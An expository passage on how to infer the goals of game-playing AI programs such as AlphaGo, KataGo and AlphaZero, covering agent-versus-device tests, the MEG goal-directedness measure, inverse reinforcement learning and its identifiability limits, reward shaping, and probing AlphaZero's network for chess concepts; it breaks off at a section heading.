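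Suppose the triangle makes three moves in three different surroundings, and each is the only best step towards the magenta balloon. The device model has no data from any of these surroundings, so it assigns each move a probability of 1/4, or 1/64 for all three. An agent heading to the magenta balloon with error rate *ε* would make all three moves with probability (1 − *ε*)<sup>3</sup>, which averages 1/4 over all error rates. Magenta is one of four equally likely goals, so the agent model assigns the moves a probability of 1/16, ignoring the small contributions of the other goals. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore (1/16) / (1/16 + 1/64), or 0.8.

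If the triangle instead goes straight down an open corridor, its surroundings stay the same, and the device model assigns a higher probability to each further step forward. It gives the three moves a combined probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6, or 1/20, and the probability that the triangle is an agent drops to 0.56. A goal explains more when pursuing it requires different reactions in different surroundings.

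Orseau and colleagues reported the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation scored 11.31 and the device explanation 18.16. The difference of 6.85 means that the path was e<sup>6.85</sup>, or about 940, times as likely under the agent explanation, which gives a 99.9% probability that the triangle was an agent. The method still classified a triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, and also one that followed the walls, though an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid them. It gave random movement a 92% probability of coming from a device.

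In one trial the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The agent explanation scored much higher than the device explanation if the model allowed the goal to change along the way, and lower if it didn't. A system whose goal is missing from the model's list of possible goals can therefore look like a device, so a finding that a system is not an agent is hard to interpret.

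Orseau and colleagues mention AlphaGo's policy network as a system that strongly invites the intentional stance, although it only reacts to the position. A mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is very short. This is an informal example, and their experiments use only the grid. To use the short description, someone also has to turn "win" into a prediction of actual moves. A computer can do this on the grid by working out the best steps to each balloon, but nobody can work out the best moves on a full-sized Go board.

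To run the test on a Go network, a researcher would need a list of possible goals, such as winning, maximising the margin and capturing stones. For each goal, the researcher would need a strong player, such as a separate network trained for that goal, to supply the best moves. The researcher would also need a fair set of devices, such as programs that choose moves from local patterns of stones.

The result would also depend on the amount of data. In the general version of the test, a device's starting weight halves with each extra bit in its description. Suppose that an exact copy of the network takes 100 million bits, and that "it plays to win" predicts each move 4 bits less well than the copy does. After 25 million moves, the copy's better predictions would make up for its length, and the test would then favour the device. AlphaGo Zero played far more moves than that in its first three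 days of training. The network would not have changed, so it would be strange to say that it had stopped pursuing a goal. The test determines which description takes fewer bits in total, counting both its length and its prediction errors, for an observer with that much data.

### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a scale. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), also builds on Dennett's work. Under MEG, a policy is goal-directed towards a quantity to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it optimises that quantity.

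The assumption has to allow for clumsy agents as well as perfect ones. For every average level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that reaches this level while being as random as possible in all other respects. They then find the one among these model policies that best predicts the real policy *π*, and measure how much better it does than guessing at random:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left( \log \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|} \right)\right]$$

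*U* is the utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome, and *π*′ ranges over the model policies. *D* is a decision, Pa<sub>D</sub> is the information available when the system makes it, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options.

The main example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse goes the right way 80% of the time, and the utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best model policy does the same, so its average log score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing has a log score of ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. On this measure, a mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum here, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the same utility function.

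MacDermott and colleagues ran two experiments in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where wind can push the agent towards a cliff on its way to a goal square. In the first, they made a good policy act at random more and more often, and its MEG fell towards zero. In the second, they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge of its corner, and computed an optimal policy for each version. MEG with respect to the true reward fell as the task became easier, since more policies would have done well on it. But when they used a neural network to find the utility function that fitted best, MEG stayed high. The optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal of just those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real one.

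The same thing should happen in Go. Suppose a position has 250 legal moves and the program always picks a winning one. If only one move wins, the goal of winning predicts the program's choice exactly, and the decision adds ln 250, or 5.5, to the score. If 100 moves win, it adds only ln 2.5, or 0.9, and if all 250 win, it adds nothing. A program whose only goal is winning would get a low score for its play while it is safely ahead.

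In the self-play games where Redmond reportedly saw leads shrink to half a point, a utility function that rewarded winning by exactly that margin could predict the late moves better than one that rewarded any win. AlphaGo's training never favoured half-point wins, so the best-fitting utility function can reflect a side effect of the program's indifference to the margin of victory.

It is also hard to separate a goal from the means to it using MEG. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy influences a target only through an intermediate variable, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the target. In Go, a program's moves affect who wins only through the final arrangement of stones. Under the best-fitting utility function, the program's MEG score for that arrangement must therefore be at least as high as its score for winning. So a high score for an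 intermediate aim is no sign that the program values that aim for its own sake.

The choice of variables also matters because any policy that always plays the same move in the same position gets the maximum MEG score with respect to its own moves, since some utility function rewards exactly those moves. MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where someone has measured it. MacDermott and colleagues note that it therefore does not show whether a goal that fits is the true one or merely correlates with it, which is the problem behind goal misgeneralisation. They suggest that looking inside the network might eventually help.

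Researchers have since measured goal-directedness in language models too. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) cites both of these tests and a 2025 evaluation of language models by Tom Everitt and others. A language model's outcomes are harder to define than a Go program's, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring how goal-directed a model is towards the text it produces would reveal little.

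Outcomes in Go are clear, but the exact method is computationally infeasible on a full board because it calculates values for every position that can arise. The method would also have to treat the opponent as part of the environment, for example as a frozen copy of the program. A weaker opponent would lower the score for winning, because more moves would win against it.

A late endgame with few moves left would be small enough, and KataGo would make a good first subject because its users can set how much it values points. One could measure its play against two utility functions, one for the result alone and one for the points margin, and then repeat the measurement with KataGo's score weights set to zero. The value for the margin should fall. If it didn't, the measure would have failed to detect a known change in the objective.

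## Can the goal be worked out from the moves alone?

We can infer something about a program's goal from its moves alone if we have a short list of candidate objectives and know how reliably the program finds good moves. We can then find the candidate that best fits the moves. But other objectives will always fit equally well, and no number of games would distinguish some of them from that candidate.

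### From moves to rewards

In reinforcement learning, a designer chooses a reward, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen in a game, such as +1 for winning and 0 for everything before the end. Training then produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a player's observed choices and estimates the reward the player is pursuing.

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all rewards for which a given policy would be optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, since every move is then as good as any other. They suggested choosing the reward in the set that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from worse policies.

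This rule is a heuristic and could mislead in Go. Once a game is decided, dozens of moves are equally good under a reward for winning, but many of them differ in value under a reward for the margin of victory. If a program's record happened to contain no slack moves, the rule might favour the margin even if training had rewarded only winning.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave every candidate reward a probability instead of choosing one. They assumed that the more reward a move leads to, the more likely the player is to make it. For a move *a* in position *s*, under a candidate reward *R*, the probability is

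$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b,R)}}$$

*Q*\* is the total reward the player can expect if it makes the move and then plays perfectly, and the sum covers every legal move *b*. The number *α* describes how reliably the player picks the better move. At *α* = 0 it plays at random, and at a very high *α* it almost always plays the best move. To score a candidate, we multiply these probabilities over all the recorded moves, then multiply by the probability we gave the candidate before seeing any moves.

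That starting probability can reflect what we know about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest that only a few states in a planning problem are likely to have high rewards. In Go, we might consider only rewards given at the end of the game.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) assigns probabilities to whole sequences of moves. When every move has a predictable effect, a sequence's probability grows exponentially with its total reward, so sequences with the same total reward are equally likely.

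The two approaches can give different probabilities for the same move. Suppose that in a Go puzzle where the opponent's replies are fixed, move A leaves three ways to finish, move B leaves one, and all four win. For a player that cares only about winning, the maximum-entropy approach makes the four sequences equally likely, so the player would choose A three times in four. Under Ramachandran and Amir's formula, the player would choose each move half the time, because both lead to a certain win. How strongly a move counts as evidence therefore depends on how we assume the player chooses between good moves.

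### Three slack moves

Suppose a program is safely ahead near the end of a game. In several positions it has two reasonable moves, one of which gives up a point. We want to know whether it is trying to win by as many points as possible or only to win.

Under the formula, a margin player with an *α* of 2.2 per point of margin gives up the point with a probability of 0.1. A win-only player has no reason to prefer either move, so it gives up the point with a probability of 0.5. Each slack move is therefore five times as likely from a win-only player, and three of them favour the win-only explanation by 5 × 5 × 5, or 125 to 1. If we began with even odds, the probability that the program plays only to win is now 125/126, or 99.2%.

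Moves that kept the point are evidence too. A margin player keeps it with a probability of 0.9 and a win-only player with a probability of 0.5, so each such move favours the margin reading by 1.8 to 1. Suppose the program gave up a point three times and kept it four times. A commentator who counts only the three slack moves will put the odds for the win-only reading at 125 to 1, which is far too confident, because the other four moves lower them to about 12 to 1.

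A move that players with either objective would choose doesn't help identify the goal, because it is equally probable under both. This is true of most moves in most games. The two tablebase lines that were identical for 205 moves are an extreme example.

The calculation also depends on the margin player's skill. If poor endgame technique makes it give up the point half the time, its probabilities match the win-only player's. The odds are then even instead of 125 to 1, and more slack moves of this kind wouldn't change them.

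Larger gifts might help distinguish a margin player from a win-only player. Under the formula, a margin player with an *α* of 0.1 per point would give up one point 47% of the time, ten points 27% of the time and twenty points 12% of the time. A win-only player with a big enough lead would give up any of these half the time. But the formula assumes that a player is equally reliable in every kind of position, which real players aren't. This one might be weak only at small endgame plays.

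The komi test for endgame puzzles would work better here, since only the player with poor technique should keep losing the point once it decides the game. But the test doesn't rule out a margin player who concentrates only when the game is close, as many people do. Any result could also come from a player with a different objective and a particular pattern of mistakes.

### Goals and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour.

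Applied to KataGo, their result allows several absurd explanations that match every move it has ever made:

- KataGo wants nothing, and its planner outputs these moves regardless.
- KataGo receives a reward for each particular move that it happens to make, and it greedily collects them.
- KataGo wants to lose, and in every position it picks the move that serves this aim worst.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these explanations can't be dismissed as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the first two contain little else. The third is about as long as the sensible explanation because it only reverses two signs. A preference for simple explanations therefore can't establish whether the system wants to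 win or to lose.

They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account of a person's preferences would be longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail. The difference may be smaller for a Go program, but an account in which the program plays to win except when it makes certain mistakes still has to specify those mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that to infer a goal we need assumptions that can't come from the behaviour itself, such as which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly make such assumptions about one another. We are in a better position with KataGo than with people because we can read its code. Its search concentrates on moves with high estimated values, so we can rule out that it deliberately picks the worst ones. But we learn this from the code rather than the moves, and it doesn't show whether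 the value estimates track winning in every position.

### Rewards that produce the same play

Even if we knew exactly how the program turns a reward into moves, we couldn't recover a unique reward from its moves alone.

The simplest reason that moves alone can't identify a unique set of scores for the outcomes is that the scale is arbitrary. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a study of chess, scores a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, which ranks all moves in the same order as AlphaZero's +1, 0 and −1. This ambiguity is harmless because both scales express the same goal.

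Football's scoring of 3, 1 and 0 makes a draw worth a third of a win, rather than half as in the usual chess scoring. A gamble that wins 40% of the time and otherwise loses is worth 1.2 points on average under football scoring, more than the 1 point for a certain draw. Under chess scoring it is worth 0.4, less than the 0.5 for a draw. We can therefore infer from a player's moves how much it values a draw compared with a win, if we know the chances it faced.

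A deeper ambiguity comes from potential-based reward shaping, a way of adding bonuses during a task without changing which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced it to help programs learn faster. Chess material makes a good example. Let Φ(*s*) be the value of White's pieces minus the value of Black's in position *s*, counting a queen as 9, a rook as 5 and so on, and let Φ be 0 once the game is over. After every move, White receives the change in Φ in addition to its ordinary reward. Over a whole game with result *z*, White's total is

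$$z + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = z + \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = z$$

Each intermediate value of Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. This leaves the value at the end minus the value at the start, and both are 0.

For example, suppose White wins a queen, loses a rook and then gives checkmate. White receives 9 for the queen and −5 for the rook. The checkmate adds 1 for the win and −4 because Φ drops from 4 to 0, so the total is 1. If White instead sacrifices its queen for nothing and then mates, it receives −9 for the sacrifice, +9 when Φ returns to 0 and +1 for the win, so the total is again 1. A program with this reward gets a large bonus for every capture, but it should sacrifice its queen exactly when a program rewarded only for the result should.

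Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for decision problems in general, including those with a discount factor *γ* that makes later rewards count for less. The bonus is then *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where *s*′ is the next position in which the player has to move. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, goes through the proof step by step. The optimal values must satisfy

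$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\bigr]$$

which means that a move is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move afterwards. Subtracting Φ(*s*) from both sides, and adding and subtracting *γ*Φ(*s*′) inside the brackets, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\bigl(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\bigr)\bigr]$$

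This has the same form as the original equation, with the bonus added to the reward and *Q*\* − Φ in place of *Q*\*. So the new reward lowers the value of every move in position *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), which leaves the best move and the gaps between moves unchanged.

Ramachandran and Amir's formula depends only on those gaps, so a player with the bonus also makes the same mistakes as often as a player without it. Neither perfect nor imperfect play could therefore show whether a player has the bonus.

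This limits what moves can show about intermediate aims. The same argument applies if we replace material with mobility, king safety or separated groups of stones. Klassen points out that if Φ is the optimal value of the position, all future value under the new reward becomes 0. The player then gets its entire reward at once, for improving its position or avoiding a decline. A player that values good positions for their own sake, but has the bonus for them subtracted at the end of the game, plays exactly like one that cares only about winning.

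Bonuses that the player doesn't have to give back, however, can change how it plays. Klassen describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. A chess program that gained from captures but lost nothing when its own pieces were captured would similarly be too eager to exchange pieces. A record of play can therefore be evidence against such an objective.

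Watching the program learn may not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping bonuses with one that receives none but starts with its value estimates raised by the same potential. For several learning algorithms, the two make the same updates throughout training, and under a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. The proof concerns algorithms that store a value for each move, so it doesn't directly cover AlphaGo Zero. But there is the same kind of uncertainty about AlphaGo Zero's early focus on captures, which could have come from a different objective or from a mistaken first estimate of what captures are worth.

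### What more data can settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out exactly what remains unknown about a player's goal after unlimited data of a given kind, assuming we know the rules of the environment and how the player chooses moves.

| What we observe | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Every best move in every position | Any change to the reward that leaves the same moves best |
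| The games of a perfect player | The same, plus almost everything about rewards in positions its games never reach |
| How often a noisy player chooses each move, with a known *α* | Potential-based shaping, and changes that leave each move's average immediate reward the same |

Noisy play reveals more than perfect play because how often a player makes a mistake indicates how bad the mistake is. Suppose one of two moves is better. A perfect player always chooses it, whether it is worth 0.2 more or 0.8 more. A noisy player with an *α* of 2 chooses it 60% of the time in the first case and 83% in the second. We can infer the gap from these frequencies only if we know *α*, since a gap of 0.4 with an *α* of 1 would also give 60%.

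The goals of superhuman programs are hard to infer from their moves alone because the programs make few large mistakes. A researcher can get more information from the policy network's probabilities or the search's visit counts. But AlphaGo Zero's search uses its own formula to allocate visits, so treating the counts as if they followed Ramachandran and Amir's formula would introduce an error of unknown size.

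The last entry in the table matters when we treat the opponent as part of the environment. Suppose the opponent answers a move in one of two ways, equally often. A reward of 0 after either answer averages 0, and so does a reward of +1 after the first answer and −1 after the second, so the program plays the same under both rewards. If the opponent gives the first answer 80% of the time, the second reward averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the two rewards predict different play.

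Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that fits the data from one environment perfectly could have any average value wherever a new environment behaves differently. The proof depends on letting rewards vary with the next position. If we consider only rewards for the game's final result, we remove most of this ambiguity, but we also assume something about the program's goal that its moves can't confirm.

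Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied a player that earns a small bonus for randomness, which makes it choose better moves more often without always choosing the best. For any observed policy *π*, we can pick whatever value *v*(*s*) we like for each position, and exactly one reward will fit:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s)$$

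Here *λ* is the weight on randomness and *T* gives the probability of each next position. The policy alone doesn't determine the rewards. With three positions and four moves in each, there are 12 rewards to find. The four move probabilities in each position must add up to 1, so the policy provides only nine independent numbers, leaving three unknowns, one for each position. The policy doesn't show whether a move was attractive for its immediate reward or for where it led.

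Data from a second environment can fill this gap. Cao and colleagues show that two players' policies together determine their reward up to a constant if the players share the same reward but discount the future differently, or face sufficiently different consequences for their moves. They warn that if the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

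In Go, the obvious way to change the consequences is to change the opponent. We would then have to retrain the program against the new opponent or change how its search predicts the opponent's replies, because the theorem assumes that the player has adapted to each environment. If a finished AlphaZero simply played someone weaker, it would go on choosing moves as though it faced an opponent like itself.

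Even this wouldn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because Cao and colleagues assume they know how the player turns rewards into choices. Without that assumption, a change in behaviour could always reflect a change in the player's mistakes.

### Inference when both players have goals

So far we have treated the opponent as part of the environment, but it has its own objective and adapts to the player. One way to account for this is to assume that the two players are in a Nash equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) explains that inferring rewards under this assumption is generally ill-posed, because many rewards are consistent with the same equilibrium and a game can have several equilibria.

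In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead assume a quantal response equilibrium, in which both players choose better moves more often but not always. As with a single noisy player, the frequency of each move shows how much the moves differ in value. Assuming linearity, they prove that the reward is identifiable in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The method covers single decisions and games of several moves.

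In Go, we could reasonably assume that the reward is a weighted sum of winning, points and captured stones. We would then estimate three weights instead of a separate reward for every position. The estimate would be wrong if the program's reward also depended on something we had left out.

Liao's approach requires knowing how noisy the players are. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates the rewards and the players' rationality together, which is closer to the situation with an unfamiliar program. But it still assumes a particular form of noise, which wouldn't fit the margin player with a specific weakness in endgames.

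### Why superhuman play needs an equally strong reference player

Every version of the calculation requires working out what a player with the candidate objective would do. A computer can do this for a small problem, but Ramachandran and Amir call it "an expensive operation" even there, and they saved time by adjusting the previous solution whenever the reward changed slightly. Their random test problems had between 10 and 1,000 states. A Go board has 3<sup>361</sup> arrangements of black, white and empty points, or about 10<sup>172</sup>, though not all of them are legal.

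A professional can tell that a beginner is chasing captures because they see the better moves the beginner passed up. Nobody can do this for a program that plays better than every professional. When it makes a move that seems to lose points, we can't tell whether it sacrificed them or found a way to gain points that we missed.

The natural substitute is another program that plays for the candidate objective. It has to be about as strong as the program under study, or the comparison will favour whichever objective has the better player. Suppose the program really plays for the margin. We compare it with a strong win-only engine, which predicts its move 60% of the time, and with a weaker margin engine, which predicts it 50% of the time. After 100 moves, of which the win-only engine predicted 60, the odds in favour of the win-only objective are

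$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.5}\right)^{60} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.5}\right)^{40} \approx 7.5$$

if we treat each engine as having a fixed rate of success. After 1,000 moves in the same proportion, they are about 550 million to 1. More data has only made us more certain of the wrong answer.

The reference player must also model the opponent correctly. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* makes this explicit by giving each chess position two values: the expected result if play continues as it would between humans, and the expected result under optimal play. The reward is the same in both cases. The researchers estimate human play with a network trained to imitate many human games, and approximate optimal play with the engine Stockfish.

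A move that sets a trap could have a high value on the human estimate and a low one on the optimal estimate. If we score such a move only with optimal play, we may conclude that the program's goal was something other than the best result, when it may just have been playing as if its opponent were weaker. KataGo's handicap adjustment can produce this kind of play without changing the program's weights on winning and points.

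### Attempts on real games

No published study appears to have used inverse reinforcement learning to recover the objective of a superhuman Go or chess program. Most work applying the method to games has involved simpler games or human players.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes an experiment on generated adventure games, where an agent collects treasure and avoids guards and traps. Ramachandran and Amir expected similar situations to have related rewards, so they built this into the starting probabilities. They also suggest that poker programs could exploit human opponents by learning their quirks, such as a fondness for certain hands.

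*Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) uses a simple two-player soccer game. An observer watches the players with the probability that the ball changes hands fixed at one value, infers their rewards, and uses these to plan its own play at other values. This is a more demanding test than reproducing the games it watched, because a reward that fits those games only by accident may fail when the probability changes.

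Larger games have been harder. *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018) adapted one of these methods to games presented to a program as images, but its results on Atari were well below expert level. This kind of failure is hard to interpret because the inferred reward may be wrong, or the program trained on it may have learned badly.

*Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports more practical success with a simple browser game. The researchers learned a reward from an expert's play and used it to change which targets the game filled in and by how much, which improved other players' expected performance. They say the learned rewards contained information about the experts' strategies and preferences, but caution that a learned reward function may not represent what a person finds rewarding. It seems an inferred reward can help people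 learn a game even if it isn't the expert's goal.

*Evaluating Go Game Records for Prediction of Player Attributes* (2015) summarises a player's games by features such as the most frequent local patterns and the number of high and low plays at different stages of the game. A learning algorithm then predicts facts about the player from this summary. Similar features could probably distinguish KataGo from AlphaGo, but identifying a system by its style doesn't show what goal it is playing for.

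Superhuman programs are much easier to study than people in one respect. *Beyond Winning and Losing* (2018), which infers the motivations of human players in large online games, notes that most existing methods need either a simulator of the game or a way to ask what the player would have done at some earlier point. Both are difficult to get with people but easy with KataGo, because the rules of Go are short and anyone can set up a position and ask the program for a move.

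### Training engines on different objectives

The most practical way to get reference players is to train them. One could train some copies of KataGo's design only to win and others only to maximise the margin, then see which group's moves are more like those of the program under study.

Existing work provides a basis for such an experiment. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) addresses whether to use score or winning as the training reward, and cites SAI, a program designed to target high scores on the 9 by 9 board. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes a Go program whose reward has a main term for winning or losing and an optional term to encourage active play. Training the program with and without the optional term would produce two versions well suited to comparison.

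Changing the rules can help answer more specific questions. Suppose we suspect that a chess program restricts the enemy king partly because it gives less weight to the risk of stalemate than people do. We could train one engine under the normal rules and another under rules that make stalemate a win for the side that causes it. The stalemate rule probably doesn't explain the moves that both engines choose. It might explain the moves on which they differ, although the new rule also changes the rest of the game.

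Two engines trained with the same objective will still disagree about some moves, because their training runs start from different random parameters and play different games. So a disagreement doesn't show that two engines have different objectives. Suppose that two win-only engines choose the same move in 70% of positions, and a win-only engine and a margin engine do so in 66%. Only the 4-point difference could be due to the objective. With 1,000 positions in each comparison, that difference has a standard error of about 2 points from sampling alone, and variation between training runs adds to this. The experiment therefore needs several engines for each objective.

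KataGo's original run took 19 days, so three runs for each of five objectives would take 285 days on the same hardware. It would be sensible to begin on a 9 by 9 board, where training takes much less compute and more of the endgames have known solutions.

Matching the engines' strength is also tricky. A margin engine will sometimes risk a win for the chance of a bigger one, so it should lose more games than an equally skilled win-only engine. If we gave it extra search until it won half their games, we would make it more skilled than its opponent. It would be better to compare each engine with others that have the same objective, judging it by how close its moves come to the best available for that objective. We can measure this directly in solved endgames.

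The choice of positions matters more than their number. Suppose slack moves have the probabilities from the earlier example, 0.5 for a win-only player and 0.1 for a margin player. If the program is win-only, it takes about nine such decisions on average to raise the odds that it is win-only from even to 99 to 1. A complete game might contain only two or three. Researchers could first run the reference engines to collect positions where they disagree strongly, then run the program under study on those positions.

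Before trusting the result, analysts should test the method on an engine whose training objective is known to its trainers but hidden from them. If the method can't identify that objective, it shouldn't be used on a program from elsewhere. KataGo's adjustable weights make a version of this test easier to set up, since one person can change the weight on points and another can try to work out the setting from the moves.

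Passing such a test would show that the method can recognise which of the experiment's objectives an engine was trained for, but not that the engine's effective objective matches it. The win-only engines all learned from similar self-play games, so they may share a mistake about which positions are winning. A program that plays just like them could make the same mistake, and the comparison would still label it win-only.

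## Can the ideas behind a move be read from inside the network?

A probe is a simple model that estimates one chosen piece of information, such as how safe a king is, from the numbers inside a network. If probes work on AlphaZero, they provide evidence about its ideas that doesn't come from its moves, which many different objectives can explain equally well. Researchers have found many human chess and Go concepts this way. One team also taught grandmasters ideas that AlphaZero had learned on its own. All of this work recovers intermediate aims, or the concepts that make them up, but not the objective.

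### How a probe works

A neural network processes a position in a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those the previous layer produced. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed a network that has 20 layers, each with 16,384 activations, before it splits into policy and value outputs.

The researchers first needed to define chess concepts in a way a computer could apply. They borrowed many definitions from Stockfish 8, which scores features such as mobility, king safety and threats. They added 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins and various pawn structures. They then calculated each concept's value and recorded AlphaZero's activations for positions in 100,000 games from a large archive of human chess.

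For each concept and each layer, they fitted a weighted sum of the activations:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{l}(x) + b$$

Here **z**<sup>*l*</sup>(*x*) is the activations at layer *l* in position *x*, and *ĉ*(*x*) is the probe's estimate of the concept. The fitting procedure chooses the weights **w** and the constant *b* to make the errors small. It also penalises large weights, which sets most of them to zero, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the team passed the sum through a function that turns it into a probability.

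They then tested each probe on 30,000 positions that it hadn't seen. The score for a concept with a range of values is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where *c̄* is the concept's average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For example, if mobility scores have an average squared distance of 4 from their mean and the probe's average squared error is 1, then *r*² is 0.75.

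The board determines every one of these concepts, so the information is always in the network's input. A good score shows that the network has put it into a form that a simple weighted sum can extract. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could work out the concept from the piece positions by itself. As checks, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes directly on the input, to see what the network's computation added, and trained others to predict random numbers, to make sure the method didn't find "concepts" where there were none.

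### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

By this test, AlphaZero's network contains a lot of ordinary chess knowledge. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe at layer 10 could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an *r*² above 0.75. Other probes predicted with high accuracy whether a queen could be captured and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, which suggests some look-ahead inside the network. A second training run gave very similar results.

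Some concepts scored badly at every layer, and many of these involved pawns. McGrath and colleagues suspect the penalty on the probe's weights was partly responsible. There are more pawns on the board than any other piece, and a probe that can use only a few activations may not be able to represent them all. A low score is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

Some of the probes' errors also revealed a difference in what Stockfish and AlphaZero include in a position's score. The team looked at the positions where the probe for Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In 12 of them it rated White too highly, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish automatically looks further ahead in the middle of an exchange, so its scoring function can ignore a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search doesn't do this, so its network has to account for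 the capture.

All of these probes start from concepts people already have. The team also tried a method that starts from the activations and summarises each layer with 36 recurring patterns (720 in total). One pattern in layer 3 appears to count how many enemy pieces can move to each square, which would help in working out exchanges. But the team couldn't interpret most of the patterns in the later layers, which are closest to the choice of move.

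### The order in which AlphaZero learned them

McGrath and colleagues saved copies of the network throughout training, so they could see when each concept appeared. Many concepts became much easier to read from the network around 32,000 steps. The network's opening play changed quickly in the same period. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it went from treating all first moves as roughly equal to preferring standard ones.

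The team also measured which concepts best predicted the network's value estimate. Material began to matter first, at about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the pieces' relative values had settled close to those that beginners learn from books.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's co-authors, approached the same question by examining games. The team had copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training play each other and gave him a random sample of 100 games from each pairing. He thought the 16,000-step version evaluated material crudely and lost because of it, while the 32,000-step version evaluated it well. In his view, the 64,000-step version handled king safety better than the 32,000-step one, and the 128,000-step version was better still at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes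 accepted a sacrifice, defended, and won with the extra material.

Kramnik gave these opinions before he saw the measurements, and the two match quite well. That makes his commentary more convincing than an interpretation of a single game. But human beginners also learn about material before king safety, so a strong player might have guessed this order without seeing any games.

His other suggestion, that AlphaZero learns tactics before positional play, has less support. The team tested it with 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones for each pair of versions. The 64,000-step version outperformed the 32,000-step one by 365 Elo points in the sharp openings and 343 in the quiet ones. The 128,000-step version outperformed the 64,000-step one by 152 and 123. If positional skill came later, we would expect the gap in quiet openings to catch up with the gap in sharp ones in the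 second comparison, and it didn't. The quiet openings also produced more draws, which tends to shrink rating gaps.

Knowing which concepts a network contains is not enough to predict its moves. Four networks trained separately with the same objective differed in how they answered the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening in which White's third move brings out a bishop. Two gave about 90% of their probability to a knight move, and the other two gave almost as much to a pawn move, which is also a respectable reply.

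### A readable concept may go unused

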